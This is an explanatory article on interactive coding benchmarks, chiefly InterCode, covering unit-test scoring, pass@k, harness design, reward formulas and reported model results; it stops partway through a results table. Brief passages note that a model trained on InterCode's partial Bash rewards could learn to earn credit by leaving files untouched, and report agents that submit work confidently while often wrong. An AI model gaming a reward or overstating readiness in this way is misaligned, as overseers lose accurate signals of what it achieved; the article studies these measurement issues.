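# Interactive coding benchmarks: InterCode, code-interpreter tests and the measurement of self-debugging

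## From writing code once to running it in a loop

An interactive coding benchmark lets a language model run the code it writes, read the result and try again before a grader scores its work. The design grew out of *one-shot generation*, in which the model writes code once from a task description and submits it without running it. Interactive benchmarks took many of their tasks from one-shot benchmarks, as well as the practice of scoring a program by executing it.

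### Scoring a program with unit tests

Two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, set the pattern for coding benchmarks in 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. HumanEval has 164 problems. Each gives the model the opening line of a function, with its name and arguments, and a docstring, which describes in plain English what the function should do. The model has to write the rest. One docstring asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list. Its examples include the list 5, 8, 7, 1, for which the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero and so 5 and 7 are in even positions.

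Software then runs the finished function against unit tests. A unit test calls the function with a fixed input and compares the output with the expected result. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a program that fails any test fails the problem.

Earlier benchmarks mostly compared a program's text with that of a reference solution, often using BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording from machine translation. But very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues tested BLEU on Codex's output and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They also wrote all their problems by hand, because Codex was trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which includes solutions to many published exercises.

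*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 tasks that crowdworkers wrote to be solvable by a beginning programmer. The median reference solution is five lines long. One task asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Each task has three tests written as assert statements, lines of Python that stop the program with an error if a stated condition is false. The prompt includes all three tests used for scoring, so a program could pass them and fail on every other input. Austin and colleagues checked for this and found that solutions usually passed further tests too.

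Passing a benchmark's tests is therefore reliable evidence of correct code only if the tests are thorough. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reported that almost every score for the models of its day was lower on *HumanEval+*, a version of HumanEval with more tests, than on the original, by up to 19.3% on a single attempt.

### The pass@k measure

A language model usually draws its output at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one try and a broken one on the next. For this reason researchers report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independently drawn solutions passes the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k programs per problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result swings a good deal from one run to another. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 in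 their experiments), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then averaged over problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs in which every program fails, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs for a problem, c = 3 of them pass, and k = 2. Ten programs form C(10, 2) = 45 pairs. Both programs fail in C(7, 2) = 21 of those pairs, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. Using the success rate of 0.3 to compute 1 − 0.7² gives 0.51. This method's estimates are too low on average because it allows the same program to be drawn twice.

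Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one passed on 70.2%, but pass@k assumes that the unit tests are available to identify a working program. Codex-S, a further-trained version, produced at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%. A high pass@100 therefore shows that a model can produce a correct program, but not that it can recognise which of its samples is correct.

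Chen and colleagues offered repeated sampling as an approximation of how programmers work, by trying things and fixing bugs. The approximation is loose because each sample is generated independently of the earlier ones, whereas a programmer learns from the error messages she reads.

### One task, seven turns

To let a model read error messages, a benchmark needs a *harness*, the software that passes the model prompts, runs its code, limits its turns and records the score. A *turn* is one action by the model, either code or a command, and the output it returns. An *episode* is one run at a task, from the instruction to the final scoring. *Execution feedback* is what running the code returns, such as printed output, an error message or test results. The grader often compares the model's work with a *gold answer*, a reference solution or its output.

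Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score for an agent, meaning a model that acts over many turns, measures the model and its harness together. The score also depends on the computing resources behind the harness. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources. One-shot scores don't depend on these resources, because the model never interacts with the machine.

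*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an early benchmark built around such a loop, includes a complete episode. GPT-3.5 has access to a database and must find the TV channel that carries a series with an episode called "A Love of a Lifetime". The instruction does not list the database's tables. The gold answer joins two of the tables with a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The prompt tells the model to write a thought before each action.

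The model began with the command `SHOW TABLES`, which returned cartoon, tv_channel and tv_series. Its next command listed the columns of a table. On the third turn it searched tv_series for the episode and got back a channel number, 700. It then queried tv_channel for the series name in the row where channel_number was 700, but it had guessed that column name, and the query returned an unknown column error. On the fifth turn it listed the columns of tv_channel, and on the sixth it repeated the query with the column id instead, which returned "Sky Radio". On the seventh turn it issued the command `submit`, and the grader compared the latest output with that of the gold query and awarded full marks.

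Yang and colleagues print a second episode beside it, in which a GPT-3.5 model attempted the same task without being told to write down its thoughts. Its first query joined two tables, table1 and table2, that do not exist. In one-shot generation, that query would have been the final answer and scored zero, however good the model was at SQL. With more turns, the model looked up the real tables and their columns, but then kept querying columns that were not listed until it had used all ten turns.

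### Four abilities inside one score

Such a loop requires at least four abilities, and the failed episode shows that a model can have some of them without the others.

One ability is finding out facts about the environment. For example, a model can run `SHOW TABLES` before anything has gone wrong, to get information that the task description left out. One-shot generation gives the model no chance to use this ability, since it either finds the table names in its prompt or has to guess them.

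Models are comparatively good at correcting an error that the output reveals. The message about the unknown column included the exact word that was wrong, so the model only had to find the right one. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, fed error messages back to seven models released in 2024 and 2025 and sorted the results on HumanEval by type of error. The models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, where the code refers to something undefined, and about 66% of syntax errors, where the code is not valid Python. When the program ran but gave a wrong result, they repaired about 45%. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), a study of four models in two programming languages, also found that models often fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly, while logic errors remained hard to fix.

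A wrong answer that raises no error is much harder to notice. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of querying a shop database for customers who have both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The first query returns customers with either status. The revised query requires a single order to have both statuses, which is impossible, so it returns an empty table. Both queries run without errors, and only comparing the result with the question reveals the mistake. In the example, that comparison leads to a third query, which is correct.

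Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, explain the difference between crashes and wrong answers by how much each reveals about the fault. A crash breaks a rule of the programming language, so the software that runs the code can detect it without any information about what the programmer wanted, and execution usually stops close to the fault. A function that adds up odd numbers when the task asked for even ones breaks no such rule. Its total is wrong only relative to an expected value, and the faulty line may have run long before the total appears. In their experiment, four Qwen2.5 models could make up to five repairs per task. Wrong answers made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, 93% on LiveCodeBench and all 40 on HumanEval.

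In that experiment, a failing test had usually already shown the model that its answer was wrong. Whether a model must notice its own errors depends on which tests it can see. The model may see the results of *visible tests* while it works, but the benchmark keeps *hidden tests* back for the final score. For MBPP, Chen, Lin and colleagues put one of the three tests in the prompt and hid the other two, so a program could pass the visible test and still be wrong. Among the LiveCodeBench tasks that still had wrong answers after the five repairs, Adnan and Kuhn found that 27.8% already passed every visible test.

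Self-debugging, in which a model revises its own code, involves both noticing errors and correcting them. Looking up a table name can raise the same score, though it is not debugging in any ordinary sense.

The remaining ability is deciding when to stop, which some harnesses don't test. The successful episode about the TV channel was *agent-ended*, meaning it stopped because the model chose to submit. The failed one was set up to be *grader-ended*, meaning the harness would have stopped it as soon as the grader found the output correct. In a grader-ended episode, the model can't spoil a right answer by continuing or submit a wrong one too soon.

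Agents that must decide for themselves when to stop often keep working after they have a correct fix, and sometimes break it. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, studied agents that fix reported problems in real software projects. They saved the agent's patch, its set of edits to the project, after every step, and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. For the two main models, the median share of steps that came after the first correct patch ranged from 35% to 60% in successful runs. Most of those steps were checks, which are reasonable for an agent that cannot see the tests. But depending on the model and dataset, between 1% and 8% of the runs that had reached a correct patch ended with a broken one. Cim and colleagues conclude that the final score mixes the ability to produce a fix with the ability to recognise that it is complete.

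The harness also affects this. In the experiments in *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after the tests it had chosen to run passed for the first time. That extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another.

The opposite fault is stopping too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the term "premature handoff" for cases where the agent gives up or hands over before gathering enough evidence or trying to recover. An agent's readiness to submit work is a poor guide to whether the work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 runs, in which one model submitted work every time but solved 44% of its tasks. The analysis covered 50 tasks and four models, which is too small a sample to show how common such behaviour is.

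The set-up largely determines which of these abilities a benchmark measures when a score rises over several turns. Arimbur allowed up to five attempts at each HumanEval problem, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 86.6% on the first attempt to 96.3% at the end. Of the four abilities, only the correction of a reported error could have produced that gain, because HumanEval leaves nothing to look up, the model saw each failure from the same tests that set the score, and the loop ended automatically at the first pass. In 2021 Austin and colleagues saw a larger rise on MBPP, from 30% to 65% over four turns of dialogue, but people had read the code and written the hints. A second attempt can also succeed without any feedback. For the model with three passing programs out of ten, drawing two programs instead of one raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.53.

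## How InterCode turns a coding task into an environment

InterCode is a framework for building interactive benchmarks out of existing collections of coding tasks. Earlier researchers who let models run code used different compilers, feedback and amounts of human help, which Yang and colleagues argue made the results hard to compare. They borrowed a common format from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards. Whatever the agent acts on is called the environment. InterCode's environment consists of a machine that runs code, a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. The agent doesn't have to learn anything, and Yang and colleagues used the format only to test existing models.

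### The formal model

Formally, an InterCode task is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard mathematical model of making decisions one after another, where each decision can change the situation and the decision-maker sees only part of it. It has six components:

- U is the set of instructions. An episode begins with one of them, such as the question about the TV channel.
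- S is the set of states the environment can be in. For a database task, a state is the full contents of the database.
- A is the set of actions. An action is either a piece of code or the keyword `submit`.
- O is the set of observations, meaning the outputs and error messages that come back to the agent.
- T : S × A → S is the transition function, which gives the next state for any state and action. In InterCode, the machine computes it by running the code. If the action deletes a file, the next state is the same file system without that file.
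- R : S × A → [0, 1] is the reward function, which scores the finished episode between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees observations, not the state itself. In the TV-channel episode, the state included every row of three tables, but the agent saw only what its own queries returned. Yang and colleagues also cut each observation to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), because 2023 models could take in only a limited amount of text.

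On turn t the agent issues an action aₜ. The machine runs it, which moves the environment from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁, and returns the observation oₜ₊₁. This repeats until the agent issues `submit` in a final state s_T. The reward is r = R(s_T, submit), and a reward of 1 means the agent completed the task. One-shot generation can be treated as an episode in which the grader scores the first action.

The software departs from this definition by giving the agent error messages as observations, which matters for self-debugging. Yang and colleagues call an action *admissible* if the machine can parse and execute it, and in their formal model an admissible action produces a new state and an observation. A query that names a missing column is not admissible, so the definition does not specify what happens next. In the TV-channel episode, the agent received the error message as its observation.

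The formula for r includes only the final state and the `submit` action, but the Bash and SQL graders compare the agent's most recent output with the gold output. The formula is therefore correct only if "state" covers the agent's most recent output as well as files and tables.

### The container and the loop

Letting a model run commands on an ordinary computer is risky, since a single `rm -rf` can delete a folder and everything in it. InterCode runs the agent's code in a Docker container, an isolated system with its own files and programs. Docker builds the container from a text file of instructions called a Dockerfile, which another laboratory can use to build the same container. The container keeps its state between turns, so a file the agent creates on its second turn is still there on its fifth.

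The surrounding software follows the interface of Gym, OpenAI's toolkit for reinforcement learning environments. A call to `reset` loads a task and restores the container. Each call to `step` passes one action to the container, logs the action and its output, and returns the output. A time limit stops code that runs too long. When the action is `submit`, `step` calls the reward function and saves a record of the episode. The sample program in the InterCode package is a short loop that calls `reset` once per task and `step` until the task is done.

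To make a new environment, a designer must provide a Dockerfile and a dataset. The designer can also rewrite the functions that execute an action, compute the reward and reset the container. Yang and colleagues built each of their environments this way in fewer than 200 lines of code.

Resetting matters because one container serves many tasks in a row. If an agent deleted a file during one task and it wasn't restored, the next task might become impossible, and scores would depend on the order of the tasks. The Bash environment resets files with git, a program that tracks changes to them. Before each task, `git reset --hard` restores files that the agent changed or deleted, and `git clean -fd` removes files and folders that it added.

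The SQL environment has no such reset. Yang and colleagues left it out because none of the SQL tasks requires changing the data, and they note that it would be simple to add. But they also gave the database account full privileges on every table, so a table that an agent deleted by mistake would still be missing in later tasks. Before each SQL task, the package's sample program only runs a one-line command to select the right database. That is why `SHOW TABLES` returned only three tables in the TV-channel episode, although the container holds 20 databases.

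### The query and the gold answer

A dataset for InterCode needs two fields. The `query` field contains the instruction in English, and the `gold` field contains either the answer or code that produces it. The *Datasets* page of the project's wiki (Yang, 2023) is stricter and requires the `gold` field to be executable code. One-shot datasets usually have both fields already, under other names, so converting one takes little work.

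InterCode's *Usage* wiki page shows a short session in which a person plays the agent. The query is for all files under `/testbed` that contain the string "text file" in their name or content, and the gold command is `grep -r 'text file' /testbed`. The person types `pwd`, which prints the current folder, then the `grep` command, which prints the matching lines, and finally `submit`, which returns a reward of 1.0.

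The grader runs the gold command and compares its effects with those of the agent's commands, so any sequence of commands with the same result earns the same reward. By default, the reward is 1 if the output and all changes to the system match those of the gold command exactly, and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues considered this too strict for most purposes, so InterCode lets designers write their own reward functions, which can use the full record of the episode and inspect the container. Yang and colleagues wrote functions for Bash and SQL that give partial credit.

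To test the Bash and SQL environments, InterCode submitted each gold command as if an agent had written it, and checked that it ran without error and earned a reward of 1. This check can find gold commands that crash and graders that reject a perfect match, but not gold commands that fail to answer the query, because each command is compared only with itself.

### Bash: 200 tasks on a Linux system

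Bash is a language for giving commands to an operating system. InterCode's Bash tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and come from *NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of commands paired with English descriptions. Ten freelancers collected one-line commands from forums, tutorials and other web pages and described each in a sentence. After filtering, 9,305 pairs remained.

The same request often has several correct answers. For "display the 5 largest files in the current directory and its sub-directories", the dataset has three of the many possible commands. No program can decide for every pair of Bash commands whether they are equivalent. Lin and colleagues therefore paid three freelancers to judge by hand whether their systems' commands were correct. They suggested running two commands in a virtual environment and comparing the outcomes, but left that for future work.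 InterCode's Bash grader works this way.

The NL2Bash requests were not ready to run because they did not refer to the files of any particular computer. Yang and colleagues started from 1,000 commands that each combine at least four utilities, which are small programs such as `find` and `sort`. They removed commands that needed unsupported tools, such as the remote-login program `ssh`, and added specific file and folder names to vague requests. This left 200 tasks in four groups. Three groups each have a purpose-built file system containing a mix of text files, programs, spreadsheets, compressed archives and hidden files. Tasks in the fourth group do not depend on a particular file system, although the results list all four groups as "file systems". The first group was designed to be harder than the others.

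Some tasks ask for information, such as the number of files in a folder. Others ask for a change, such as moving a folder or adding a line to a file, and some ask for both. The reward therefore combines the printed output with the changes to the file system. The grader makes a list of changes for the agent and another for the gold command. Each entry consists of a file path and the word "added", "changed" or "deleted". With the set notation written as counts, the reward is

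R = 0.34 × similarity + 0.33 × (1 − erf(m)) + 0.33 × c/n

where m is the number of entries that appear in only one of the two lists, n is the number that appear in both, and c is the number of those n files that the agent altered correctly. Yang and colleagues describe the three weights as arbitrary.

The similarity term compares the agent's latest output with the gold output. The grader turns each text into a list of weighted word counts (TF-IDF) and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists. The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if their word counts are in the same proportions.

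The middle term covers changes that the agent missed and changes that it should not have made. The Gauss error function, erf, rises steeply from 0 towards 1 as m grows, with erf(1) = 0.843 and erf(2) = 0.995. One wrong change therefore removes 84% of this term, and a second removes almost all the rest. The term is therefore almost the same for an agent that made three needless changes as for one that made thirty.

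For the last term, the grader computes an md5sum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for each file that both sides altered. Files with the same contents have the same md5sum. If the two sides altered no files in common, n is 0 and the grader counts the fraction as 1.

This rule has odd effects on partial credit. Yang and colleagues illustrate the Bash environment with a task to combine all text files under `/testbed` into a single file. The gold command writes the result to `concated.txt`, a name that the query does not mention. Suppose an agent writes exactly the right contents to `all.txt`. One expected file is missing and one unexpected file is present, so m is 2, and since no entry appears in both lists, the last term counts in full. Neither command prints anything, so if the grader treats two empty outputs as identical, the reward is

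0.34 + 0.33 × 0.005 + 0.33 = 0.67.

An agent that created no file and whose last command printed nothing would have only one mistake on its list. It would earn 0.34 + 0.33 × 0.157 + 0.33 = 0.72, more than an agent that did most of the job. Tasks that only require the agent to find information have a similar problem. An agent that leaves the files alone gets both file-system terms in full, so even a completely wrong answer earns 0.66. A partial Bash reward is therefore a poor guide to how much of a task the agent completed.

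A reward of 1 is more informative. Yang and colleagues say the agent gets 1 only if its output matches the gold output exactly, but the formula is slightly looser, because word counts in their usual form ignore word order. If a task asked for a sorted list of file names, the same names in the wrong order would have a similarity of 1.

### SQL: 1,034 questions about databases

The SQL tasks come from Spider, a dataset of English questions paired with SQL queries. InterCode uses all 1,034 questions in Spider's development set, the portion meant for testing systems during development. The questions cover 20 databases, which Yang and colleagues converted to the format of MySQL, a widely used database system. They did not change the questions or gold queries.

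The result of a gold query is a list of records, or rows, such as ("Ross", 29). The grader first measures how far the agent's records overlap with the gold records, and then multiplies the overlap by a factor for their order:

R = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G| × (τ + 1)/2

A is the agent's latest output and G is the gold output. The fraction is the number of records the two lists share divided by the number in both lists combined, counting shared records once. This is called intersection over union, or the Jaccard index. Duplicates within a list count separately. In an example by Yang and colleagues, the agent and the gold query each return five records, and both include ("Ross", 29) twice and ("Rachel", 27) once. They share three records out of 5 + 5 − 3 = 7, so the overlap is 3/7.

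τ is Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two lists agree on order. It is the number of pairs of shared records that are in the same order in both lists, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The result is 1 if the order is the same throughout and −1 if one list is the reverse of the other. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts this to a factor between 0 and 1.

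Suppose the task is to list the four oldest students, from oldest to youngest, and the gold query returns Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan. The agent's query returns Ana, Cara, Ben and Eli. The lists share three of five distinct names, so the overlap is 3/5. The shared names form three pairs. Ana comes before Ben and Cara in both lists, but Ben and Cara are swapped. Kendall's tau is therefore (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, and the order factor is (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. The reward is 3/5 × 2/3 = 0.4, and the task counts as failed.

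Because of the order factor, an agent that returned all the right records in exactly the reverse order would receive a reward of 0, the same as for an error message. The formula applies this factor to every question, even those that do not ask for an order. A database may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one, so a correct query could in principle receive a lower reward because its rows came back in a different order from the gold query's.

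The order of values within a record also matters, so the grader does not accept (29, "Ross") in place of ("Ross", 29). Yang and colleagues justify this by arguing that field order is an important part of answering many SQL questions.

Kendall's tau is undefined when the lists share only one record, because there are no pairs to compare. This must be common, since many answers are a single number or name. The TV-channel episode earned full marks for the one record "Sky Radio", so the software presumably handles this case separately.

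### Python: 117 functions to write

InterCode takes 117 Python tasks from MBPP, the set of beginner problems with three unit tests each. The agent has to write a function, as in the original benchmark, but it can now try out versions in a Python interpreter, install packages and write its own tests. Yang and colleagues could not find a way to start a normal interpreter in the container that would both run commands automatically and log every turn, so they wrote a small program that simulates one and passes code and output back and forth.

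After the agent submits, the grader runs MBPP's unit tests on the function. The reward is the share of tests that pass, so with three tests it is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The grader doesn't compare against a gold output, and nothing the agent printed before submitting affects the score. HumanEval would fit into the same environment with little more than renamed fields.

Yang and colleagues report model scores for Bash and SQL but not for Python. They also sketch an environment for Capture the Flag, a security puzzle in which the agent has to find a hidden string.

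### Success Rate and Error %

The main measure is the *Success Rate*, the share of episodes with a reward of exactly 1. The reward of 0.4 for the list of students and the reward of 0.72 for creating no file both count as failures. Most of the oddities in the Bash formula therefore do not affect the published Success Rates. They would matter if someone trained a model on the partial rewards, because the model could learn to get the 0.66 that comes from leaving the files alone.

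*Error %* is the share of actions that are not admissible, meaning the machine could not parse or execute them. In the successful TV-channel episode, one of the seven actions failed this way. Error % does not measure whether answers are correct. Wrong queries often run without error, so an agent could have an Error % of zero and fail every task. A failed action can also be a useful step, as it was in the TV-channel episode.

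### Only the latest output counts

In the Bash and SQL environments, the only output the grader checks is that of the last command before `submit`. An earlier output doesn't affect the reward, even if it was the correct answer. In the prompt for ReAct, a strategy in which the model writes a thought before each action, the model is told that submitting "indicates that the previous observation is the answer".

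An agent that chooses when to submit must therefore finish on the command that produces the answer. In the TV-channel episode, the model submitted right after the query that returned "Sky Radio". If it had run `DESC tv_channel` again before submitting, to check that it had used the right column, the grader would have compared the column descriptions with the gold record and given a reward of 0. The model would have had to repeat the successful query after the check.

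The whole answer must also be in that one output. The model found the channel number, 700, with one query and the name "Sky Radio" with another. This was enough because the gold record contained only the name. If it had included both, the model would have needed a final query that returned them together. Stating them in a sentence would not have counted, because the grader reads only what the database returns.

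Bash tasks combine this rule with a different one for files. Changes to the file system add up over the episode, and the grader compares the final file system with the initial one. An agent can move one folder on its second turn and another on its fifth, and both moves count. It may also create a temporary file, but the file counts as a needless change unless the agent deletes it before submitting.

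Printed output does not accumulate in this way. Only the latest output is scored, so an agent can fail a task by checking its work. Suppose the task is to move a folder, and the gold command does so with `mv`, which prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent runs `mv`, then runs `ls` to confirm that the folder has moved, and then submits. Both file-system terms are at their maximum, but the latest output is a list of files, while the gold output is empty. The reward is below 1 and the task counts as failed, although the agent did what the instruction asked. To pass, it would have to finish with a command that prints nothing.

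The same check would cost nothing in InterCode's Python tasks, where the grader tests the submitted function and ignores the output.

In Bash and SQL tasks, the latest-output rule therefore requires the agent to know that its last output is its answer and to arrange its final commands so that the answer comes last. This has little to do with writing or repairing code. The requirement applies only when the agent ends the episode, because an episode that the grader ends stops at the first output that earns a reward of 1.

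## What InterCode's scores show about interaction

Yang and colleagues tested seven language models on InterCode in 2023, and all seven solved more tasks with ten turns than with one. GPT-4 gained the most, going from 9.1% to 73.7% on the SQL tasks. These gains reflect more than self-debugging. Only GPT-3.5 had both a large gain and a test of where it came from, and most of its gain came from looking up the names of tables and columns. The ten-turn set-up also gave the models help from the grader that they would not have in ordinary use.

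### Scores with one turn and with ten

The InterCode paper compares one-shot generation, called *Single Turn*, with *Try Again*, which gives the model up to ten turns. It tests three models from OpenAI, two from Google (the "bison" models) and two with open weights, all run with almost no randomness in their output. The table gives their success rates in percent.

| Model | SQL, one turn | SQL, ten turns | Bash, one turn | Bash, ten turns |
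|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 73.7 | 34.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 7.4 | 15.6 | 24.6 | 38.7 |
| text-bison-001 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 22.5 |
| chat-bison-001 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 | 24.5 |
| StarChat-16B | 8.9 | 9.7 | 17.7 | 23.7 |

These models are long out of date, and the scores matter now mainly for how the experiment produced them.

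With one turn, the models' scores on the SQL tasks were close. GPT-4 scored below text-bison-001 and solved only 19.8% of the questions that Spider classes as easy. The models had no list of tables, so they had to guess the right names to write a correct query. With ten turns, GPT-4 was 61 points ahead of text-bison-001. Interaction therefore revealed some difference between the models that the one-turn scores had hidden.

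The gains on Bash were smaller, at 14.5 points for GPT-4 and 12.0 for GPT-3.5. Yang and colleagues point out that Bash instructions often contain words that match useful Linux commands, or clues about how the files are arranged, so the model has less to find out. The error rates fit this explanation, since 90.2% of GPT-3.5's first SQL commands in Try Again episodes failed to run, compared with 23.1% of its first Bash commands.

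### The grader's help during an episode

After each command in a Try Again episode, the harness sent the model both the command's output and its reward. According to the prompt, a reward closer to 1 meant the command was closer to the correct answer. The episode ended when the reward reached 1 or after ten turns.

Because the model is shown the reward, it does not have to detect its own mistakes. This matters most when a command runs without an error but returns the wrong answer.

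In one published Bash episode, for example, the instruction was to "count md5sum" of all Python files in a folder and its subfolders. GPT-3.5 counted the files and got 4, a fair reading of an unclear request. Its second command counted them another way and got 4 again. The gold command instead calculates a single md5sum from those of all the files. Nothing in the output suggested that 4 was wrong, but the reward was below 1, and on its third turn the model printed an md5sum instead of a count.

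The same episode shows that a reward can also mislead. On its fourth turn, the model printed an md5sum whose last 29 characters match the gold output as published. An md5sum has 32 characters, so the published gold output appears to be missing its first three, and the model had probably found the right answer. The visible difference was that the model's command had removed the hyphen that the `md5sum` program prints after its result. The episode continued for six more turns and counted as a failure.

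A model can also use partial rewards to judge whether it is getting closer to the right answer. If a query returns some of the right rows, the model can change one condition and check whether the reward rises. In *Review, Refine, Repeat*, Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) tested the value of such information on a different task, turning rough sketches of web pages into code. They scored each page by how closely its layout matched a reference page and, in each round, showed the model its highest- and lowest-scoring attempts so far. They set the randomness of the output close to zero, so that extra attempts alone would bring little variety. Drawing more attempts and keeping the best one stalled at a layout score of about 21.9, while showing the model its ranked attempts raised the score to about 26. The reference-based score was therefore useful as feedback, and the gain did not come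 merely from more attempts.

The automatic ending gives the model a separate advantage, because the model no longer has to recognise when its answer is correct. For the same sequence of commands, the score can be higher when the grader ends the episode than when the agent does, but never lower.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning questions. When the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer, two rounds of revision lowered GPT-3.5's score to 74.7% and GPT-4's to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. These models could not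 run code to check their work, so the loss on coding tasks may well be smaller.

More recent models still benefit from being told whether they are right. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared ordinary self-reflection with revision after the model was told only whether its first answer was correct. This information raised accuracy for all five models tested, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 points for GPT-4o. The weaker models gained mainly by keeping answers that were already right.

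Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on 234 of InterCode's SQL tasks. The agent could submit only once per episode, and it solved 75% of the tasks. When it made five separate attempts at each task, at least one was correct for 82% of them. No information passed between the attempts, so the 7-point gain came entirely from having more attempts and a grader to pick out a correct one.

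Yang and colleagues chose the automatic ending deliberately, because they wanted Try Again to show how well models correct errors when given feedback, more than how well they solve problems overall. This is a reasonable way to study correction, since a model that doesn't notice an error can't correct it. The set-up is less convincing as a model of human software development, which they also intended it to resemble as closely as possible. Programmers see error messages and test results, but they rarely have a number that measures how far their output is from the right answer, since they would usually not need the query if they already had that answer.

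GPT-4 produced the right output at some point within ten turns, with a running score to guide it, on 73.7% of tasks. This rate doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would have given a user the right answer.

### How much of the gain came from finding names

Yang and colleagues tested whether interaction helped only because it let models look up a database's schema (the list of its tables and columns). They added the relevant schema to both prompts and reran three of the models.

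| Model | Without schema, one turn to ten | Gain | With schema, one turn to ten | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.5 to 47.3 | 36.8 | 67.9 to 72.8 | 4.9 |
| text-bison-001 | 11.5 to 12.9 | 1.4 | 61.4 to 63.9 | 2.5 |
| chat-bison-001 | 7.9 to 9.9 | 2.0 | 49.2 to 54.9 | 5.7 |

Giving GPT-3.5 the schema reduced its gain from interaction by 31.9 points, or 87%, so most of the original gain came from discovering names that the one-turn prompt had left out. GPT-3.5 also did much better when it had the names from the start (67.9% with the schema and one turn) than when it had to look them up (47.3% with ten turns and no schema).

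The gain fell partly because a model that already solves 67.9% of the tasks has less room to improve. But it also fell as a share of the tasks that GPT-3.5 had failed in one turn, from 41% without the schema to 15% with it. The remaining tasks were probably harder, which may also explain some of this drop.

Google's two bison models, by contrast, gained almost nothing from ten turns without the schema, and slightly more with it. GPT-3.5 benefited from being able to look up names because it did so effectively, which the bison models mostly did not.

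The remaining 4.9 points correspond to about 51 of the 1,034 questions. The gain was 2.0 points on easy questions, 8.0 on hard ones and 6.1 on the hardest group, as one would expect if the extra turns helped with complicated queries. Yang and colleagues conclude that models "still benefit greatly" from interaction when they have the schema. That seems too strong for a gain of this size, especially as models were still shown the reward and the automatic ending was still in place. Some of the gain may also have come from looking at the data. A schema lists a column called "country", for instance, but does not show whether its entries read "USA" or "United States". Yang and colleagues found that models continued to inspect individual records, which the researchers considered important for solving tasks efficiently.

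The 4.9 points are also not a strict upper limit on self-debugging. A model that corrects its query after an "unknown column" message is repairing its own code, and providing the schema removes most occasions for such repairs. But the model makes these errors only because the prompt did not include the names.

GPT-4 was not part of this experiment, so its gain of 64.6 points cannot be divided in the same way. GPT-4o-mini, a later model, still had some trouble finding table and column names on its own. Sarukkai and colleagues tested it with another InterCode prompt, which displays the reward and ends the episode when the reward reaches 1. The model solved 73% of the tasks without the schema and 84% with it.

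There was no comparable experiment for Bash. A list of the files in each file system would be the nearest equivalent of a schema, and adding it to both prompts would show how much of the Bash gain came from exploration.

### When the model decides to submit

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with two strategies in which the model ends the episode itself. In ReAct, it writes a thought before each action, as in the successful TV-channel episode. In Plan & Solve, it writes a numbered plan and then carries out the steps one at a time. Neither prompt shows the reward. The "failed commands" column in the table is InterCode's Error %.

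| Strategy | Who ends the episode | SQL success | Bash success | Average turns, SQL / Bash | Failed commands, SQL / Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Turn | ends after one command | 10.5% | 34.5% | 1 / 1 | not reported |
| Try Again | grader | 47.3% | 46.5% | 7.25 / 6.15 | 46.4% / 24.9% |
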